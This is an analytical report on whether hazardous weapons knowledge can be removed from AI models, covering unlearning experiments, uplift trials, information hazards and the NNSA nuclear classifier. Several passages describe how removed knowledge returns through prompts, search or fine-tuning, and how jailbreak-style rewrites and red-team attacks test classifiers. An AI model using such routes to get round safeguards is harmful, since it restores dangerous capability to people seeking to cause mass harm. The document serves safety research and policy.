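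Wu and colleagues taught four models, all now old, 700 facts about 100 invented people and 48 rules about family relationships, such as that a woman's husband's child is also her child. They then tried to remove one relationship at a time. To stop a model from deducing the target relationship from what remained, they could have to remove more than ten other facts. None of the four unlearning methods they tested could remove at least 80% of a smallest set of facts that would prevent the deduction while keeping at least 80% of everything else. Even with 80% of such a set removed, the target relationship could still be deducible.

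Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran a similar test on two recent models with about 30 billion weights each. For each model, they chose 100 target facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. One example is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, which also follows from their having the same parents. The researchers searched each model for chains of facts that supported the targets, then compared three forget sets. The first held only the targets, and the second added every supporting fact they had found. The third instead added a "minimum cut", the set of supporting facts with the lowest total score that breaks every chain found. A fact scored higher if the model was more confident about it.

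The table shows results for NPO with ordinary training on a retain set. A blocking score of 0 means the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means they are all broken. The other columns show how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

| Forget set | Gemma, blocking | Gemma, nearby answers unchanged | Qwen, blocking | Qwen, nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
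| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.883 | 89.1% |

The minimum cut is clearly the best compromise on Qwen. On Gemma it left many chains at least partly intact, perhaps because the search had missed them. Asking Gemma questions found 828 valid chains, and reading further concepts from its inner layers raised the total to 1,376. But a reference map built from the novels contained 2,794 chains within Gemma's knowledge. A developer working on hazardous science would have no such map to check for chains the search had missed.

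The figures for nearby answers understate the loss of other knowledge, because Wang and colleagues left the supporting facts out of that measure, and in a hazardous subject those facts would mostly be permitted science. The blocking score measures only whether the premises survive, and a separate model judged whether they supported the target. A high score is therefore good evidence that a known chain of inference is broken, but a low score doesn't prove that the changed model would infer the target from the remaining premises.

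### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Even after a developer completely removes a concept from a model, a user can reintroduce it in a prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *UnUnlearning* of a model that knows that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger but keeps "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras. If a user then describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

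A better unlearning algorithm wouldn't help in this example, because a model that had never read about tigers would be just as easy to teach. Shumailov and colleagues argue, without experiments, that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect filters to have limits too.

The argument is strongest when the missing piece is short, the user already has it, and the model has kept everything else. In the *Heron* example, removing the departure time sacrificed the fewest permitted answers, but anyone who watches the ship leave can type the time into the prompt. Removing the distance sacrifices more permitted answers and protects even less, since the user can measure the distance on a chart. The best premise to remove is therefore one that few permitted answers depend on and that users would struggle to supply. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues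 considered the second condition when choosing what to delete.

In other cases, removal still makes misuse harder. A user may not know which piece is missing, or may be unable to tell a correct version from a wrong one. *Deep Ignorance* supplied the right abstracts in the prompt, but a novice would have to find them first.

Some knowledge may also be too large or too diffuse to supply in a prompt. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of Treutlein and colleagues' training documents in its prompt than after training on thousands of them, and it essentially failed the city task. This is weak evidence about current models, because the researchers didn't let GPT-3.5 reason step by step, and GPT-4 did better in early trials.

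Who runs the model also matters. If a company hosts it, the company's filters can check any missing knowledge that a user types in. Someone who has downloaded the weights can type anything without anyone seeing it.

### What better reasoning and search change

With a search tool, the condition for successful removal becomes

$$F \notin \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup P \cup W,\; R\big)$$

P is what the user puts in the prompt and W is what the model can look up. Removing a forget set shrinks only K. If the *Heron*'s departure time is on a public website, a user can still find it with one search after it is removed from the model. Much of the hazardous knowledge that developers have tried to remove is also in W, because it comes from published papers.

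Better reasoning enlarges R, because a model that can follow longer chains of inference can derive more from the same facts. A forget set that blocks F in one model may therefore fail in its successor, or in the same model given more time to reason. The developer could remove more premises to compensate, but each removal may also eliminate permitted answers, as in the *Heron* example.

Government secrecy has the same weakness. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) forbids staff to enter classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved networks. It doesn't discuss what an approved system might infer from an agency's unclassified files, although such a system could combine thousands of them far faster than a person.

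Removing knowledge can still hinder a model that has access to search, because without background knowledge it may look for the wrong thing or fail to recognise the right paper. The Nth Country physicists needed three years even with a good library, but a model can read much faster than they could. How much a gap in training would slow a model down is still unknown, because Wang and colleagues tested only what their models had retained, and Shumailov and colleagues tested no models.

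## Should the boundary follow topics, effects or uplift?

A developer will probably need more than one of topic, effect and uplift to set the boundary, because they serve different purposes. Labellers can sort pages by topic, and often by the effect a page describes, but they cannot judge uplift from the page alone. Uplift is how much a source of help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what it would be without that source, so it depends on the person and on what else they can use.

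A rule based on subject would keep a laboratory handbook page about preventing contamination in cell cultures, because the page names no dangerous microbe. A rule based on steps in a harmful process might remove it, since someone growing a pathogen would also have to keep cultures clean. A purpose rule would base the decision on who is reading the page. A capability rule would base it on what a model could do after training on many such pages. An uplift rule would base it on how much better someone would do with that model than with the handbook, which is already available in the library.

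| Criterion | Evidence it needs | Errors it invites | Can a labeller apply it to one page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or agent | A list that specialists keep up to date | Removes news and medicine; misses unlisted relatives and general methods | Usually |
| Step in a harmful process | A threat model | Removes ordinary techniques; misses routes that nobody foresaw | Sometimes |
| Intended purpose | Knowledge of who wants the information and why | Believes liars or suspects honest people | No |
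| Resulting capability | Models trained with and without the material | Misses material that teaches the capability indirectly | Only with a list based on such experiments |
| Uplift | Controlled studies of people | Results change with the participants, the comparison and the date | No |

A boundary based on attack steps can easily turn into one based on topics, as happened with WMDP. Li and colleagues began with the steps of an attack, but their biology forget set ended up as papers chosen by subject. Subjects are easier to label than steps. A labeller can see that a page is about a certain virus, but buying equipment or growing cells looks much the same in a weapons programme and a vaccine factory.

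A step rule could still be more precise than a subject rule. If specialists knew at which step attackers usually fail, a developer could remove only the knowledge attackers need to get past that step. But specialists disagree about which step it is.

### Purpose in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 relies more on purpose than any of the rules described so far. Article I (in the text published by the legal database PacLII) bars member states from ever developing, producing, acquiring or keeping chemical weapons. A fixed list of substances would have defined these weapons poorly, because chemists keep inventing new substances and industry needs many of the old ones.

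Article II instead defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This is called the general purpose criterion.

The treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for model United Nations students, explains that a chemical intended for weapons counts as a chemical weapon whether or not it is on a schedule. Chlorine is on none of the schedules and water companies use it every day, but it is a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. The treaty also allows police to use tear gas for riot control but bans its use as a method of warfare.

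People can lie about what they intend. *Fundamental Provisions*, from NACWC, the Indian authority for the treaty, explains that the condition on types and quantities is there to stop people from abusing the exception for permitted purposes. If a company says it makes pesticide but holds a hundred times more of an ingredient than its sales could explain, inspectors have reason to doubt it.

Neither condition carries over to text. A page may reveal why its author wrote it, but the boundary is meant to stop a reader, whose purpose the labeller can't know. Most of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set were presumably written to understand or prevent disease, so a rule based on the author's purpose would exempt them from removal. Text also has no quantity to check. The closest equivalent is the amount of detail, which Li and colleagues used to select computer security passages, but someone repairing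 a weakness may need as much detail as someone attacking it.

A company that runs a chatbot knows more about a user's purpose, because it can see a whole conversation and perhaps the user's identity. Even then, it may be easier to judge what the work could lead to than what the user wants. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used the chatbot Claude for research that could have supported harmful work, a description that leaves the scientists' purpose open. A purpose rule therefore makes more sense for deciding who may use a model than for deciding what a model should know.

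### Biosecurity Data Levels

A capability rule sorts material by what a person or model could do after learning from it. The outcome definitions in US research policy are similar but apply to experiments. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the data that train biological AI models, such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter controls than the one before.

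| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | For users with accredited identities |
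| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses from families likely to infect people | For approved uses |
| 4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become more dangerous than known natural forms | For users screened in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. The proposal covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

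Bloomfield and colleagues take their main evidence from two models whose developers excluded viral data. ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins, and this noticeably reduced its performance on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a similar model for genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and it did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

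Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses. It became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This is good evidence that the excluded data mattered, because restoring some of it restored some of the ability. Anyone with both the weights and the data can therefore undo the exclusion, which is one reason to control the data instead of relying on each developer to leave it out.

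These experiments support the lower end of the scale much better than the upper end. Both developers excluded a very broad group of viruses, roughly what level 1 covers. Neither experiment compared level 2 data with level 3 or level 4 data, so the finer distinctions are based on what biologists expect.

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its training data, and that measurements of what a virus does are especially important because its behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone. Yet several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large amounts of such data, the researchers' scale would need revision, since it ranks plain sequences near the bottom. The researchers call their examples preliminary and ask for systematic tests that add and remove particular kinds of data.

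The wording of the levels is also a weakness. They cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise as vague in dual-use research policy. They propose that an independent board of experts turn the levels into objective rules that specify the virus families, types of data and amounts. A scientist would then check a dataset against a list. The board would decide what to list based on capability, but the scientist would be applying a subject rule.

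Restrictions could slow the response to an epidemic, when laboratories around the world need to share data within hours. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That seems right for public health, and it avoids the trouble officials had with COVID-19 and the select agent list. But the exemption would permanently release data on viruses that have proved able to spread, and later models could train on that data.

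### What a claim of uplift has to specify

Uplift is the closest of the five criteria to what a developer ultimately wants to know, which is whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon, list what researchers must settle before they measure it:

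- who the users are
- what those users could consult without the model
- which attacks the study covers
- how experts will score the results
- how large a difference has to be before it counts

Changing any of these can change the conclusion about the same model. For example, participants in the biology part of the study had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not completed a biology degree, so their results are a poor guide to how much a model would help someone with a doctorate.

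A labeller who judged uplift page by page would keep almost all published material in the training data. Anyone with internet access can already read an openly published paper, so the paper gives that person no uplift over the internet. However, a model trained on a million such papers may give them a great deal of uplift.

The comparison also shifts over time. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial meant to estimate how much risk the release of the company's new model, Beam, would add. Novices wrote plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Even a large trial of this kind can miss risk that builds up over several releases, because each of ten successive models might add only a little to the one before, although the tenth is far more helpful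 than the first.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

A forget set can reduce uplift only if attackers lack written knowledge, and some scholars of weapons history think they mostly lack tacit knowledge instead. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied how nuclear weapons were developed and what their designers remembered. They distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and copy it, while tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so it passes from person to person.

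MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They argued that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

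The Nth Country Experiment is compatible with this view, because its three physicists only had to produce a design on paper. Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in 2014. If these scholars are right, removing even a perfect forget set would leave the main barrier unchanged. A model full of written knowledge would also be less dangerous than it looks, so a developer would have less reason to accept collateral loss.

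In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think biosecurity specialists rely too much on this barrier. They distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is in the body, like muscle memory. "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a group that has learned to work together.

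Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that some kinds of misuse would need only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual engineering biology competition.

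Those figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The distinction between kinds of tacit knowledge is more useful for drawing a boundary. A forget set can include weak tacit knowledge once someone has written it down, for instance in a forum post about why an experiment keeps failing, but not muscle memory. Such a post may not name a dangerous agent, so a list of subjects would tend to miss it.

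Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA and a laboratory robot carried them out successfully. The test covered only one common procedure in a well-equipped laboratory, but joining the DNA did not rely on a person's manual skill.

### What tests of models and novices have found

By early 2025, models were very good at answering questions about laboratory problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the best models released up to October 2025 scored almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting questions. It also reports that models first beat experts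 on questions that included laboratory photographs in mid-2025.

These results are evidence that models contain knowledge beyond what is in textbooks. They don't show that a beginner could use the answers, but several studies have tested that directly.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer tasks under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

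Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% when they used models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the overall improvement at 4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

The one exception to the improvement was a long virology task in which all participants received the key research paper at the start. Those with models scored 0.53, against 0.58 for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models usually help partly by finding the right literature. The evidence is limited, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If they are right, a forget set might remove some of this uplift from a model working alone, but a search tool could restore it.

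AISI found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The laboratory results were much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory, on tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

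Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group did better on most of the individual tasks. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, against 55.3% for the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls this a positive but not statistically significant trend.

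The headline comparison is fragile, because two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without models and 27% with them.

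A later analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND weakens the trial's apparent support for the tacit knowledge argument. Participants in both groups had rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work. For the later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to follow the 77 people in the model group through one of the hardest tasks.

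Sixty of them requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 chose an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The other 31 had plans that would have failed regardless of their manual skill, and the models had often given them bad advice.

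Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people with a workable plan failed. Some of the 31 who planned incorrectly might also have failed in the laboratory with a correct plan. But 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, so repeating the trial could produce a larger effect.

Poor analysis was also a barrier in this task, separate from manual skill and missing text. Participants already had the information needed to choose the right materials, but the models analysed it badly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found a similar problem in much newer models. The best one, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of tasks that required a complete plan for a common laboratory procedure. The failures were rarely due to missing basic knowledge. The models tended to skip checks that an experienced biologist routinely makes. A forget set doesn't target that kind of reasoning,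 and general progress in AI will probably improve it, so developers can't rely on poor planning as a safeguard. Removing knowledge could still make a plan fail.

Gupta and colleagues extended their study of written plans beyond biology to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared non-experts who had a model from the start, non-experts who had only a search engine, and people who planned first without a model and then revised their plan with one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated some model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

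Good instructions from a model therefore don't establish uplift, because a user might have found equally good ones elsewhere. Uplift studies can also help developers draw a boundary. WMDP has no questions on radiological weapons, so a developer who relied on it could miss the one area where this study confirmed that a model helped.

### Which criterion suits which field

For biology, the boundary should be based mainly on effects. Developers could run training experiments to find out which kinds of material give a model a dangerous ability, then turn the results into a list of subjects and described outcomes for labellers to apply. This is practical for sequence data, where leaving out a whole group of viruses has had a measurable effect. It is harder for prose, because a model can learn the same idea from many kinds of text, and nobody has run an equivalent experiment on each kind.

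In chemistry, a topic-based rule would need a second condition. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention provide a public list of chemicals, but a forget set based on them alone would miss chlorine, and removing all knowledge of chlorine from a model would be absurd. A labeller could instead flag text that combines a listed chemical with a step that has little civilian use. Text on purification and analysis would usually be kept. The forget set would be small, and a capable model might reconstruct some of the removed knowledge.

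A subject rule works better for nuclear weapons than for the other fields. Weapon design is a fairly distinct subject with few civilian uses, and governments have spent decades itemizing it. Reactor physics and medical uses of radiation are close enough to it that they would need explicit protection from removal. Radiological weapons are more difficult because hospitals and industry routinely handle radioactive sources, so the step involved matters more than the subject.

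Cybersecurity is the worst fit for a forget set. AISI calls AI's cyber abilities "inherently dual-use", and notes that misuse may be easier to guard against in fields where the knowledge has fewer harmless uses. Someone testing a company's defences goes through much the same stages as an intruder, so a boundary based on topic or attack stage can't separate the two. A boundary based on capability can't either, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. The difference is usually whether the computer's owner has given permission, which a page of text doesn't show.

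A developer could still exclude working attack code for specific flaws that nobody has repaired. Such a rule would be narrow enough for a labeller to apply, and each entry could expire once most users had installed the repair. It would do little about a model that can find new flaws itself. For other cybersecurity knowledge, it makes more sense to control who may use the strongest models and for what, and to measure uplift for defenders as well as attackers. A model that helps both may make computers safer if defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can use them.

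## Can a boundary be shared and applied without spreading the hazard?

Developers can share a boundary fairly safely by making it less exact or showing it to fewer people, but either choice makes it harder to apply or check. A precise description of dangerous knowledge is useful to anyone looking for that knowledge. A good forget set is worse, because it gathers the most dangerous texts in one place after specialists have sorted them from everything else. That selection isn't public, even though the papers in it may be, just as the government still withholds the reading list used in the Nth Country Experiment.

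### How a warning can help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types apply to forget sets:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen.
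- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a potent fact or idea, even one that is already public.

The texts in a forget set are mostly a data hazard, while the rule for choosing them is mostly an attention hazard. An attacker has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find one that works, and defenders who publish a list of their worst fears shorten that search. Trying to hide the list can also backfire, because an attacker who notices may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

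Bostrom catalogues these harms without estimating how common they are. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that when other countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. It also reports that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the group's deputy leader then relied on Western journals and textbooks for methods. The planned attack never took place, and nobody can tell how far either programme would have gone without the warnings.

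How much a published boundary would help attackers depends on who they are. Lewis and colleagues reason that if attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know the easily discovered facts, so sharing those facts mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might not discover even an easy fact on their own. When a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to reveal.

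A forget set chosen for uplift would consist largely of those hardest pieces, so the better it was, the more its list of entries would help an attacker. A list with "virology" as its only entry would reveal almost nothing, but using it would remove a great deal of permitted science.

Security classification guides have the same problem, because a guide must describe a secret well enough for staff to recognise it. A rival who read the entry for the imaginary *Heron* would learn that the ship's ice limit is worth finding out, and why. Officials therefore classify some guides and withhold many others from the public. But staff without the necessary clearance cannot use a classified guide.

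### Ways to limit what a boundary reveals

| Approach | Who knows the exact boundary | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Remove proxy knowledge | The specialists who chose the proxy | Texts and questions close to the hazard |
| Keep the list secret | The developer | The finished model, perhaps with a general description of the list |
| Share a less sensitive version | Government specialists | Indicators that a developer can apply |
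| Have officials test the model | Government specialists | A test result |

Proxy knowledge, which WMDP uses, is the most open of these approaches because anyone can repeat an experiment with the public questions. But a developer has to trust that removing the proxy also removes the knowledge it stands for, and the WMDP paper checked this on only one model.

A secret list can be more exact, but each developer has to find its own specialists and may repeat mistakes that another has already corrected.

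Official testing keeps the exact boundary inside the government. In October 2024, President Biden asked the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The Trump administration finished a broadly similar framework in August 2026. It gives officials a 30-day preview of new frontier models, and its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary, concentrates on the models most capable of cyberattacks, and does not let the government block a release. Officials could use the same arrangement for weapons knowledge.

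A test result is a poor guide to what a developer should remove. If officials report only that a model failed, the developer has to guess which knowledge was responsible, and may remove a whole field of knowledge to be safe. Explaining the failure would reveal part of the rule that defines which knowledge is hazardous.

### The nuclear indicator list

The best-documented attempt to share a less sensitive version concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic reports that NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous information from its model Claude. The agency then gave the company a list of indicators for distinguishing conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine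 or policy.

NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. The navy could do something similar for the *Heron* by listing the kinds of question about the ship that should make a newspaper's editors suspicious, without telling them how thick the ice can be.

Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen. NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, and NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

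The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of weapons queries benign.

Those percentages also reveal roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so the share of harmful prompts was

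$$\frac{100 - 96.2}{100 - 94.8} = \frac{3.8}{5.2} \approx 73\%$$

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless, and zero mistakes on 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%. Even wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts could matter, because real attempts to design a weapon are rare. If 100 of a million conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and, at that 1% rate, wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

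Anthropic acknowledges that the test's invented prompts were clear examples, whereas real conversations often fall into grey areas. NNSA supplied both the indicators and the example prompts, so the classifier and the test would probably both miss any danger that NNSA's specialists overlooked. The final figures are probably too favourable if Anthropic calculated them on prompts it had already used to guide its refinements.

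Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations, where it produced some false positives. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately concerning. Anthropic gave no error rates for ordinary traffic.

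The classifier monitors conversations without changing what the model knows. A developer could try using the same indicators to label training text, but some of the context would be missing. The second system corrected mistakes by comparing conversations, and a single page from a physics textbook has nothing similar to compare.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer seems to have announced doing so.

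The partnership became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of AI, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The dispute did not concern the classifier, but a company that relies on an agency's specialists to define its boundary can lose their help for unrelated reasons.

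### From written rules to training examples

Someone has to turn a list of indicators into many labelled examples before a classifier can learn from it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic automated this step. They begin with a constitution that lists permitted as well as restricted kinds of content. In the company's own illustration, recipes for mustard are permitted and recipes for mustard gas are not. The rest of the process works as follows:

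1. A language model writes prompts and answers for each kind of content, both permitted and restricted.
2. The model translates and rewrites them, sometimes in the style of known tricks for getting round safeguards.
3. The researchers train one classifier on the prompts, to check what users ask, and another on the answers, to check what the model writes.

This constitution is used to generate training examples, unlike those that Chen and colleagues tested for Anthropic's pretraining filter. A small classifier can learn the rule from the examples and apply it with little compute. The permitted entries provide the near misses, which resemble hazardous content but are allowed. When the rule changes, the researchers can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

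This method makes a boundary easier to share, since companies could exchange general rules without handing over any dangerous text. But if the generated examples are realistic enough to train a classifier to recognize harmful answers, some of them may be harmful answers themselves, and the company has to guard them as it would a forget set.

Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a single technique that got most of the forbidden answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A later version increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for its successor.

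These averages are poor measures of how the classifier treats scientific questions, just as a general knowledge score did not show RMU's damage to virology. If one conversation in a hundred concerned biology or chemistry near the boundary, and all the additional refusals fell there, an overall increase of 0.38 points would mean refusing another 38% of those conversations, and a rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5%. The true figures could be much lower, since some refusals are correct and others occur in unrelated subjects. Neither average shows how many harmless virology questions the classifier blocks, which is what a virologist needs to know.

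Wrongly blocking a question is easier to fix than wrongly removing the knowledge needed to answer it. Blocking leaves the knowledge in the model, so the company can restore access by adjusting the classifier or exempting a verified laboratory.

### When outsiders can't check the boundary

A dispute over botulinum toxin shows how withholding information can make a hazard harder to judge. In 2013 researchers identified what they believed was a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Lewis and colleagues recount that the researchers asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and that the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence also prevented most other scientists from working on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and disputed the claim about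 antitoxins. Secrecy had delayed this correction, but sharing samples with selected laboratories eventually made it possible, so full publication was not the only remedy.

Developers of AI models could make the same kind of mistake about a boundary. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the hazard categories they gave their labelling model, and companies withhold more. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against weapons misuse, is a redacted version of an internal document. The company removed information that could help attackers, but also proprietary information and unfinished analysis. Readers can't tell why a given passage was removed, so they can't tell whether it contained a dangerous detail or a weak argument.

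The White House framework is a more extreme case. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September 2026, although according to Constantin the framework, unlike its benchmarks and thresholds, is not classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a boundary that only its authors can see.

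Secrecy may also give less protection than its drawbacks suggest. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified the design, according to CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?*. Classification kept his design from circulating, but his sources stayed public. Similarly, keeping a forget set secret doesn't hide the public texts it contains, although it does hide which texts the specialists selected.

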